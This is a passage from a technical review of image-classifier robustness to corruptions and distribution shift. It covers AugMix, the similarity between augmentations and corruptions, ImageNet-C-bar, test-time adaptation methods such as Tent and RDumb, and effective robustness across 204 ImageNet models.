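p, p₁ and p₂ are the network's class probabilities for the original picture and its two mixed versions. L is the usual penalty for a wrong answer on the original. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the average distance of the three sets of probabilities from their mean. It is zero when all three agree, so this term pushes the network towards giving the same answer for all three pictures, with a strength set by λ. AugMix cut the average error of four network designs on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%.

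Hendrycks and colleagues took care to keep the test corruptions out of training. They removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout from their list of augmentations and used no noise or blur. For the same reason, when they compared AugMix with a patch method, they replaced the patch method's Gaussian noise with uniform noise.

### Why leaving out the test corruptions isn't enough

Motion blur is, in its simplest form, an average of shifted copies of a picture, because a camera that moves sideways during an exposure records many slightly shifted views on top of one another. AugMix also shifts pictures sideways and averages the results, so some of its training pictures look motion-blurred even though its list of operations contains no blur.

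Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, checked whether this matters. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one type of operation overlaid as in AugMix, and tested them on motion blur. The networks trained with geometric operations, such as shifts, did much better than one trained on clean images. Those trained with colour operations showed no gain.

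To find out how general the effect is, Mintun and colleagues needed a way to measure how similar two alterations are. Comparing pixels wouldn't work, because two fogs can look the same to a person and differ at every pixel. They used the last hidden layer of a trained classifier, which turns each picture into a list of numbers, or features. Let g(x) be the features of picture x. The features of an alteration t are the average change it causes:

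f(t) = E over x of [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ]

For CIFAR-10 they averaged over 100 pictures. They trained the classifier with only the default augmentation, so that its features would not depend on the methods under study. The distance between two alterations is the straight-line distance between their lists of numbers.

An augmentation method produces a whole spread of alterations, and the obvious summary would be its centre. Suppose, in an invented example with a single feature, that a corruption lies at 10 and that a method produces alterations at −10, 0 and 10 equally often. The centre of the method is at 0, a distance of 10 from the corruption, yet a third of the training pictures contain something very like it. Mintun and colleagues therefore use the closest alteration instead of the centre. Their minimal sample distance, or MSD, is

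MSD = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − E over c of [ f(c) ] ‖

where A is a sample of alterations from the augmentation method, 100,000 of them in these experiments, and c runs over random instances of the corruption.

A small experiment supports the choice of the minimum. Networks trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur were tested on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between centres grew steadily, but the test error and the MSD both stayed low until the share was almost zero. A few similar examples are apparently enough to keep the error low, probably because networks can fit rare training examples well.

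### Distance predicts error

For the main experiment, Mintun and colleagues took the nine basic operations of AugMix, five geometric and four that change colour, and trained networks on every possible subset, 512 augmentation schemes in all. For each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, they compared each network's error with the MSD between its augmentation scheme and the corruption.

They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when sorting the schemes by distance gives the same order as sorting them by error, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. It exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Brightness varies a lot between clean pictures, and they suspect that the features represent it poorly. When a different network supplied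 the features, most of the correlations were slightly lower, and the same three corruptions had the lowest.

The number of operations in a scheme could explain the correlation. A scheme with more operations has more chances to produce something close to any given corruption, and it may also make a network more robust for unrelated reasons. Two results count against this explanation. Adding solarisation, which like impulse noise puts bright pixels into a picture, sharply reduced the distance to impulse noise but barely changed the distance to motion blur. Adding sideways shifts mainly reduced the distance to motion blur.

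The stronger evidence comes from an experiment that kept the number of alterations fixed. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 alterations from AugMix, sorted them by distance to the test corruptions, and trained networks on small subsets. Training on about 100 of the closest alterations worked slightly better than using all of AugMix, which normally supplies about 5 million. Training on the most distant ones raised the error by about 5 percentage points.

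The published methods followed the same trend. Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions and to glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels and so looks rather like noise. AutoAugment, whose policies include contrast changes and blurring, was close to contrast and defocus blur.

### Ten corruptions far from the first fifteen

These results imply that a method could do well on ImageNet-C because it is close to the corruptions used there, and still do poorly on others. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators found online, each at ten levels of severity. They assembled 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions each. They kept only candidates on which an ordinary network's average error was within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C, because otherwise the most distant set would probably just have been the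 hardest. For each new corruption they measured the distance to the nearest one in ImageNet-C, and chose the ten that contributed most to the overall distance.

ImageNet-C-bar includes checkerboards, sparkles, concentric sine waves, several kinds of patterned noise, and the rippling distortion of light through water. People can still recognise the objects, but few of these corruptions resemble everyday camera faults. The benchmark is therefore a better test of generalisation to unfamiliar corruptions than of performance in the conditions where cameras are used. Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection procedure before they looked at any augmentation method's results, so they could not have chosen corruptions to target particular methods.

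The table gives average error rates for ResNet-50 networks as plain percentages, not mCEs. Each gain is the baseline's error minus the method's, and the last column divides the second gain by the first. The table also includes two other methods: Stylized ImageNet, which trains on repainted photographs, and ANT, which trains on noise that a second network learns to make as damaging as possible.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of gain kept |
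|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

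Every gain is smaller on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on ImageNet-C, so that benchmark alone gives no reason to prefer either. On the new corruptions, AugMix is 4.2 points better, and Patch Gaussian is barely ahead of ordinary training. The gains also shrink on CIFAR-10, where Patch Gaussian's falls from 10.0 points to 3.3 and AugMix's from 15.9 to 11.1.

Even the remaining gains depend on a few corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error by 34 points on the blue-noise sample, a fine-grained noise, and by 31 on single-frequency noise. Those two account for more than two-thirds of its 9.4-point average gain, while it gained almost nothing on checkerboards, sparkles and inverse sparkles. The blue-noise sample also looks rather like impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues concede that its large measured distance from the original corruptions may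 be a failure of their measure. Without the blue-noise sample and the checkerboard, the errors would be 57.4% for the baseline, 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix.

### Is the new test simply harder?

Mintun and colleagues used an ordinary network to match the new corruptions to the original ones in difficulty, so the new ones might still be harder for better networks. They checked this with five models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation.

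| Model | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 pretrained on weakly labelled pictures | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student training | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4 | 41.6 |

Three of the five did better on the new corruptions, one did about the same, and one was 1.1 points worse. ViT-S's lead over the baseline grew from 13.6 to 16.6 points. This pattern would be unlikely if the new test were harder for all good networks.

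It is not a perfect control, because the five models differ from the augmented ResNet-50s in design and some of them in training data, and Noisy Student uses augmentation alongside other techniques. Similarity also can't explain every decline in the first table, since Stylized ImageNet doesn't resemble any of the 15 corruptions but still lost two-thirds of its gain. Mintun and colleagues suggest that repainting mostly changes fine texture and so helps with corruptions that damage fine detail, which are less common in the new set.

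AugMix and DeepAugment still clearly outperform ordinary training on corruptions that nobody had in mind when designing these methods. Methods that alter images in many different ways mostly kept over half their gain, whereas the two built around noise kept 13% and 41%. Robustness does generalise between alterations that look alike, so training on one simple operation can protect a network against many complicated corruptions that look broadly similar. Adding unrelated operations does little harm as long as a similar one remains in the mix. Broad methods therefore have an advantage, because their training is more likely to include something that resembles the next corruption.

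In a recent experiment, Yang and colleagues tested their filter-selection method on both benchmarks, using 11 combinations of network and training recipe. The method lowered the mCE by an average of 3.7 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 on ImageNet-C-bar. The gain was smaller on ImageNet-C-bar in nine of the 11 cases and disappeared in four.

But their figures for AugMix differ from the earlier result. Their AugMix network's mCE was 3.9 points lower than an ordinary ResNet-50's on ImageNet-C and 4.6 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar, so its gain did not shrink. A gain of 3.9 is small for AugMix, which suggests that they trained it differently. Mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels, gained 5.0 points on the old corruptions and 8.0 on the new ones. Gains therefore often shrink from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C-bar, but whether they do depends on the method and how researchers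 train it.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) offers another account of which augmentations help. It considers how many augmented images stay close to the original, without reference to any test corruption. Every method that produced such images improved overall robustness compared with ordinary training, across corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of visual style. AugMix produced many and did very well, while a style-transfer method produced none and gained nothing. The style-transfer result is hard to reconcile with the 5.7-point gain from Stylized ImageNet, which also relies on style transfer. Closeness to the original can't easily explain why Patch Gaussian loses so much more than AugMix when only the test corruptions change, but the two accounts are compatible and both may be partly right.

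### A validation set made of corruptions

Mintun and colleagues compare the pursuit of robustness to unknown corruptions with ordinary machine learning, treating augmentations as the training examples and corruptions as the test examples. Both sets are tiny, with nine basic operations in AugMix and 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Researchers have also been adjusting their methods while watching the score on those 15.

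The usual remedy is to hold some examples back. Researchers would choose methods and settings using one group of corruptions, the validation set, and report results on another group that is unlike it. Both groups would use the same ImageNet photographs but different kinds of corruption. ImageNet-C's validation corruptions don't serve this purpose because they include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which closely resemble corruptions in the test set. A method chosen using them could work well on ImageNet-C and on little else.

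A split of this kind would have exposed the difference between Patch Gaussian and AugMix, but once the held-out corruptions are public, designers can tune to them too. The split also needs a measure of dissimilarity, and the blue-noise sample shows that the available one can be wrong. Still, some researchers now report separate scores for the original and the dissimilar corruptions, as *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) does for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

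### Does the robustness survive a change of task?

Engineers usually use a trained ImageNet classifier as the backbone of another system, such as an object detector, by adding new layers for the new task and continuing training. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022), Yamada and Otani tested whether corruption robustness carries over to the new system. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50, two robust ones (one trained with ANT, the other with DeepAugment plus AugMix), and Swin-T, a vision transformer of similar size with no special robustness training. The tasks were detecting objects in COCO and labelling every pixel of the varied scenes in ADE20K. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types to the test pictures and measured the percentage of its clean score that each system lost.

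Much of the robustness carried over when the backbone was frozen and only the new layers were trained. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost about 29% of its score on both tasks, and the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix lost about 18%. These figures are averages over the four corruption groups, weighted by the number of corruptions in each.

Freezing usually gives a less accurate system, however, so engineers normally let the whole network keep learning. The results of that were less encouraging:

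| Percentage of clean score lost | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ANT | DeepAugment with AugMix | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 17.3 | 15.8 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| COCO detection | 26.5 | 23.6 | 21.8 | 18.1 |
| ADE20K segmentation | 24.4 | 23.6 | 21.4 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10 classification | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 7.3 |

On ImageNet, DeepAugment with AugMix cuts the loss by almost half. The ImageNet losses are far smaller than those on the full ImageNet-C, so they are useful only for comparison within this experiment. After retraining, it cuts the loss by 18% in detection and 12% in segmentation, and on CIFAR-10 the ordinary network is the most robust of the four. The corruptions are the same throughout, so dissimilar corruptions can't explain why the advantage shrinks or disappears. Yamada and Otani think further training overwrites the features that made the network robust.

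Swin-T wasn't the most robust classifier on ImageNet, but it lost the least performance in detection and segmentation. The paper attributes this to its architecture, which retraining doesn't change. This is reasonable, although one transformer and one convolutional design are limited evidence for a general claim. Larger versions of Swin were also mostly more robust, but the largest improved on the middle-sized one in segmentation only when it had been pretrained on a larger dataset than the standard ImageNet.

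Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, found the same fragility when moving between classification datasets. They trained networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, then tried to transfer the robustness to CIFAR-100 using only clean CIFAR-100 pictures. Averaged over three network designs, an ordinary CIFAR-100 network got 52.6% right on a mixture of clean and corrupted test pictures. Retraining every layer of the robust network gave only 53.0%. Freezing it and training only a new final layer gave 17.3%, because features learned for ten classes are too limited to distinguish a hundred.

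Their own method did better, at 57.1%. It trains the new network to match the robust network's pattern of similarities among internal responses to a batch of pictures. This closed about a third of the gap to a network trained directly on corrupted pictures. They tested on the four validation corruptions of ImageNet-C, and their robust networks had trained on the other 15, so the result concerns transfer to a new dataset and is little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of corruption.

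## Models that adapt to the corruption while being tested

For ImageNet-C, researchers normally test a frozen network that processes each picture separately. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the network to the corrupted pictures as they arrive, without using their labels or the original training data. It can therefore measure the corruption that is present, whereas anyone designing an augmentation method such as AugMix has to guess which corruptions the network will meet.

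### Replacing the stored statistics

Batch normalisation, which many image networks use, rescales each feature z to (z − μ)/σ, where μ is the feature's mean and σ its standard deviation. The network calculates μ and σ from the current batch of images during training, but afterwards uses values stored from the training set. If fog or noise shifts the features, the stored values no longer match their mean and standard deviation, so later layers receive inputs outside the range they were trained on.

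Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the stored statistics with those of the corrupted test pictures. A small batch gives unreliable estimates, so they also tried blending the two:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ_train + n/(N + n) · μ_test

Here n is the number of test pictures in the batch, and N is how many pictures the training statistics count as. They blended the variances in the same way and did not change the network's learned weights.

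ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 65.0 with batches of eight pictures, and to 62.2 with all 50,000 pictures for each corruption at each severity. Its accuracy on the corrupted pictures rose from 39.2% to 48.6% and 50.7%, respectively. The table shows how the result depends on batch size.

| Test pictures in the batch | mCE when N = 1 | mCE with the best N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 |
| 2 | 98.1 | 69.6 |
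| 4 | 81.1 | 67.5 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 | 66.8 | 63.3 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 62.2 |
| 64 | 63.3 | 61.7 |

Even one picture helps, because each feature has a value at many positions in it, which is enough for a rough mean. This estimate is noisy, so the best blend gives a single picture a weight of only about 6%. With a weight of 50%, the network does worse than AlexNet. Using more than 32 pictures adds little improvement.

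Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) got almost the same result in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*. They reported that ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.7%, and found that about 32 images were enough for a large gain. The method also helps networks already trained with augmentation. In the tests by Schneider and colleagues, it lowered the mCE of the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 53.6 to 45.4.

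Rescaling can't restore information that a corruption has destroyed. Schneider and colleagues therefore infer that the features the network relies on often survive in the corrupted pictures, and that much of the accuracy is lost because those features are on the wrong scale. New statistics took 14.5 points off the mCE but didn't improve accuracy on ImageNetV2, a set of newly collected ordinary photographs.

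### The case against the frozen protocol

Schneider and colleagues argue that the frozen protocol understates robustness in many, but not all, applications. Dirt on a factory inspection camera stays there from one picture to the next. A hospital scanner that differs from the one used for training differs in the same way for every patient, and a car in a sandstorm records thousands of sandy frames. In each case, the system has unlabelled examples of the corruption, but the usual ImageNet-C score is for a model that does not use them. Schneider and colleagues propose reporting two more scores alongside the frozen one, one after the model adapts to eight pictures and one after it adapts to the full set.

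Adaptation can change how methods rank. ANT, which trains on deliberately damaging noise, beats AugMix when both networks are frozen, with an mCE of 63.4 against 65.3, but after full adaptation AugMix leads with 51.0 against 53.6. The advantage of training on Stylized ImageNet over ordinary training also shrinks, from 7.4 points to 2.7, which suggests that correct statistics provide much of the same benefit without retraining.

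The understatement may be smaller for models trained on far more data. Adaptation improved a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet by 9.9 points. It improved the same design by 0.1 points when the model had first been trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and made a larger version 1.6 points worse. Schneider and colleagues think that training on so many pictures had already removed most of the shift in the features. The method also doesn't apply to most vision transformers, because their form of normalisation stores no training statistics to replace.

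### Training on the network's own confidence

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went further and kept training the network during the test. With no labels to learn from, they minimised the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability the network gives to class c. Entropy is zero when the network is certain and grows as it spreads its probability over more classes. An even split between "truck" and "bus" has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has 0.06. Confident predictions are more often correct, so confidence can partly stand in for the missing labels.

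Tent first recalculates the normalisation statistics for each batch. It then adjusts a scale and a shift for each feature, which together make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. The network labels each batch before learning from it, so an update helps only with later pictures. On ImageNet-C, Tent had an average error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new statistics alone and about 61% for a frozen ResNet-50. Neither adaptation method improved results on ImageNetV2. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

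Tent's weakness is that entropy doesn't depend on the correct label. A network that labels every picture a toucan with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the best value Tent can reach. Wang and colleagues saw that optimising on a single picture allows a similar shortcut, assigning all the probability to the most likely class, so they optimise shared parameters over a whole batch. That makes the shortcut harder to find, but labelling every picture a toucan would still minimise entropy. Confident mistakes also affect the next update, so errors can accumulate. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes the end state as a model that assigns all its inputs to a few classes.

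A model's confidence becomes less reliable as it adapts, even when the corruption stays the same. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, ran Tent on CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise and found that the calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, tripled. Anyone who uses low confidence to spot likely mistakes would get too few warnings from the adapted model.

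### A stream of 7.5 million pictures

Early ImageNet-C tests could hardly reveal a slow collapse, because researchers reset the network before each combination of corruption and severity. Later tests ran the 15 corruptions one after another at the highest severity, in a stream of 750,000 images with abrupt changes. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a stream ten times as long, called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC).

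Every picture in CCC has two corruptions. One weakens in steps of a quarter of a severity level while the other strengthens, and then a third corruption starts to replace the second. Press and colleagues chose each step so that a frozen ResNet-50 would stay at roughly 34%, 17% or 2% accuracy throughout, depending on the difficulty level. Harder pictures are therefore unlikely to explain a lasting fall in an adapting network's accuracy. Press and colleagues ran each level nine times, with three orders of corruption and three speeds of change, and called a model collapsed if its accuracy fell below the frozen network's.

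The table gives ResNet-50's average accuracy in per cent. CoTTA learns from a slowly changing copy of itself and restores a random 0.1% of its weights to their original values at every step. ETA minimises the entropy of its predictions but skips images that it is uncertain about or that are too similar to earlier ones. EATA is ETA with a penalty for moving away from the original weights.

| Method | Older stream | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
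|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent, CoTTA, RPL, SLR and CPL all performed worse than the frozen network at every level of CCC. ETA collapsed on Medium and Hard, although it had performed very well on the older stream. Replacing the statistics never caused a collapse. This method recalculates them for each batch and carries nothing forward, so errors cannot accumulate.

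Press and colleagues propose a baseline called RDumb, which runs ETA and restores the original network every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 pictures. It had the highest accuracy on all four streams. Frequent restarts lower accuracy only slightly because ETA reaches its peak after about 12,500 pictures. The exact interval also made little difference on the validation corruptions, where accuracy stayed between 46.0% and 46.7% for any interval from 500 to 2,000 steps.

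EATA was the only earlier weight-updating method that did not fail on CCC with a ResNet-50, but it did fail with a vision transformer. On CCC-Medium, that network scored 38.5% with EATA, 42.0% when frozen and 50.2% with RDumb. Resetting does not always help, though. With a Swin transformer on CCC-Hard, RDumb scored 8.0% and the frozen network 9.3%. A reset removes accumulated damage, but it can't prevent any harm that adaptation does within the first 1,000 steps.

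### Fixed teachers and better-timed resets

One popular defence, which CoTTA uses, is to train a "student" network on the predictions of a "teacher" whose weights are a moving average of the student's. After each step,

teacher = β · teacher + (1 − β) · student

with β usually set to 0.999. The averaging makes the teacher steadier, but it also absorbs the student's mistakes. After 10,000 steps, the original weights' direct share of the average is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%.

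In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tried leaving the teacher unchanged. They trained the student with a contrastive objective, which teaches it to give similar features to altered versions of the same picture. On one pass through the ImageNet-C corruptions, accuracy was nearly the same with a moving teacher (35.5%) as with a fixed one (35.4%). When they repeated the sequence 20 times, accuracy fell to 22.1% with the moving teacher but averaged 36.9% with the fixed one. On CCC, accuracy was 5.8% with the moving teacher and 31.8% with the fixed one, compared with 16.8% for the frozen network.

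In another test, with CoTTA, a teacher that moved ten times more slowly beat the fixed one over 20 repetitions but did much worse over 100. Such a test shows stability only for the length of stream tried, including for the fixed teacher. Sójka and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which they read as suggesting that the teacher-student design prevents collapse by itself. The survey's formal definition of continual adaptation also allows no resets, which would rule out RDumb.

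Lim and colleagues keep the resets but object to their fixed schedule. RDumb resets even when the network is performing well, discards everything the network has learned during testing, and loses accuracy for a while after each reset. Their method monitors how far the predictions in a batch concentrate on a few classes. If the concentration rises above its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, and it resets more of them when the excess is larger. On CCC-Hard, concentration and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88, so concentration could be used to detect falling accuracy without labels. The size of the weights would be a worse signal, since Press and colleagues found that it grows sharply only after accuracy has collapsed.

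Lim and colleagues report a 44% improvement over the previous best result on CCC-Hard. This is presumably a relative gain, which would be about four percentage points if measured from RDumb's 9.6% accuracy. The network would still mislabel most of the pictures.

### When the corruption doesn't persist

Adaptation relies on a corruption lasting and affecting many inputs. Schneider and colleagues removed these conditions by shuffling all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together. New statistics then lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A frozen ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the batch, had a lower error, 57.3%. A website that receives each picture from a different phone faces conditions closer to those of this shuffled test than to those of a camera in a sandstorm.

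The pictures in a batch also need to show a mixture of classes, so Schneider and colleagues advise researchers to shuffle the test pictures. A car stuck behind trucks in fog doesn't get such a mixture, so its new statistics would describe trucks as well as fog. Adaptation also can't help with an auto-rickshaw, because minimising entropy only makes the classifier more confident in a wrong label.

A frozen score therefore estimates how a network handles an isolated corrupted picture, such as the first frame after a car enters a fog bank. An adapted score estimates how the network performs after adapting to more pictures of the same fog, and means little without the batch size, the order of the pictures and the length of the stream. Comparing the two kinds of score can mislead. Wang and colleagues compared Tent's 44.0% error on an ordinary ResNet-50 with 50.2% for a frozen network trained with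 ANT, and claimed a new best result. When Schneider and colleagues recalculated the ANT network's statistics from eight pictures at a time, its error fell to 43.9%.

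## 204 ImageNet models on newly collected photographs

New normalisation statistics made ResNet-50 much more accurate on ImageNet-C but no more accurate on the newly collected photographs of ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch in 204 ImageNet models, which they tested under 213 conditions, some synthetic and some natural, gathering about a billion predictions. They concluded that robustness to synthetic shifts often carries over only weakly, or not at all, to natural ones. *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which first appeared at about the same time, reported that some of it does carry over. Both papers studied the models of 2020 and 2021, so neither shows how today's much larger models behave.

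### Photographs that nobody altered

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 in 2019 by repeating the original ImageNet collection as closely as they could. *Prompting without Panic* (2025) uses it as a test of natural shift and gives its size as 10,000 photographs covering all 1,000 classes. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the original, according to *The Many Faces of Robustness*. It also cites a re-analysis by Engstrom and colleagues, who traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the new photographs were selected. After they corrected for the bias, a drop of about 3.6 points remained.

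If Engstrom and colleagues are right, ImageNetV2 is mostly a slightly harder sample of the same kind of photograph and only a mild distribution shift. But Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people labelled the old and new photographs about equally well, which would be surprising if the new ones were simply harder.

ObjectNet departs more obviously from ImageNet. Its makers photographed objects at random rotations, from various viewpoints and against various backgrounds, so a familiar object may appear upside down in an unlikely room. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and Taori and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on ObjectNet with its accuracy on the ImageNet pictures of those classes. Borji found problems with some of ObjectNet's labels, but accuracy still fell substantially after he allowed for them.

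Two further sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust (1,109 images) and YTBB-Robust (2,530 images from YouTube), consist of video frames. For both, Taori and colleagues first measured accuracy on one chosen frame from each clip, called the anchor frame. They then tested each model on up to 20 neighbouring frames that people had judged similar to the anchor, and counted the model as wrong if it mislabelled any of them. This second score depends on the worst frame, as in an adversarial test, but the frames differ because the camera or the object moved slightly, not because someone altered the images.

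ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs in 200 classes. Researchers downloaded labelled photographs from Flickr, DuckDuckGo, iNaturalist and other sites, and kept the ones that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Researchers still use the dataset. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), which studies ways of adapting OpenAI's CLIP models, includes ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2 among its tests.

Because of how ImageNet-A was filtered, its results change sharply at the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50. Models below that level scored close to chance (0.5% with 200 classes) on ImageNet-A. Above it, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. On unfiltered test sets, models lost less accuracy to begin with, but the loss shrank only slowly as models improved.

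The bend makes sense if weaker networks tend to share ResNet-50's mistakes. They then fail on the same pictures as ResNet-50, while stronger networks soon get right the ones that were hard only for ResNet-50 and similar networks. Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language research. Swag, a test of everyday reasoning, was also filtered against existing models. When it came out, the best of them scored 59%, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. A very low score on a filtered test can therefore make the test seem harder than it is for models in general.

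### Effective and relative robustness

A model with higher accuracy on ordinary pictures usually has higher accuracy on shifted ones too. To find out whether a robustness method adds anything, Taori and colleagues first work out how accurate an ordinary model of the same quality would be on the shifted pictures. Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of model f on the original test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. The effective robustness of f is

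ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where β is the baseline, the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same original accuracy.

They fitted β to the 78 standard models, which had learned from the usual ImageNet training set without any special robustness method. The fit is a straight line after both accuracies have gone through the logit transform:

logit(β(x)) = a·logit(x) + b, with logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) )

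The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.4 on the logit scale, while a rise from 89% to 99% is a step of 2.5. Taori and colleagues chose this scale because it gave the straightest lines. For ImageNetV2, the line explained nearly all the variation among standard models (r² = 1.00). r² was 0.95 for ObjectNet and for the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 for the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust, whose categories match ImageNet's less well.

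Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models but give no baseline for them, so the baseline in this table is invented.

| | Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Baseline (invented) | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 68% | +7 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 80% | −4 points |

On the shifted pictures, model A scores 7 points higher than an ordinary model with the same accuracy on the original test set would, and model B scores 4 points lower. B is still more accurate than A on the shifted pictures, so it is the better choice for use on them. Effective robustness is useful to someone developing a training method, who needs to know whether the method improves accuracy on shifted pictures by more than would be expected from its effect on accuracy on the original test set.

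Effective robustness also doesn't favour weak classifiers, as relative mCE does. On a balanced test set with 1,000 classes, a classifier that labels every image "toucan" is right 0.1% of the time, so its effective robustness can't exceed 0.1 points.

But a method can raise effective robustness by making a model worse. One ResNet-50 in the tests, trained on pictures with defocus blur, classified only 31.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% for its normally trained counterpart. It still had an effective robustness of 1.3 points on ImageNetV2 because its accuracy there was higher than predicted for such a poor model, but that isn't a reason to use it.

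Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness,

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

where f is the original model and f′ is the same model with the robustness method applied. This is simply the gain in accuracy on the shifted pictures. They count a method as useful only if both ρ and τ are positive.

The video results show why both effective and relative robustness are needed. Adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand tiny, deliberately harmful changes to the pixels, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on those of YTBB-Robust. But for the ResNet-50 versions, the average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points respectively. Their accuracy fell less between the anchor frame and its neighbours than the trend predicted, but the training had reduced their ordinary accuracy so much that they were still less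 accurate on the difficult frames than without it.

### Large gains on corruptions, almost none on ImageNetV2

Besides the standard models, the collection included 86 that used a robustness method and 30 trained on much more data. With the standard models, these published counts add up to 194, not 204. The table shows a selection of the models. Its corruption column gives average accuracy over 38 corruption settings. Some corruptions appear twice, once loaded from ImageNet-C's saved files and once generated afresh, so the figures differ from those for ImageNet-C alone.

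| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on corruptions (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.53 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | +0.73 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.08 |
| ResNet-50 trained on four ImageNet-C corruptions | 72.7 | 51.8 | +0.05 |
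| ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2 | 47.3 | +2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram pictures | 82.7 | 60.8 | +1.59 |
| ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google pictures | 79.2 | 53.5 | −0.23 |

DeepAugment with AugMix raises accuracy on corrupted images by almost 17 points, but the network's accuracy on ImageNetV2 is almost exactly what its ordinary accuracy would predict.

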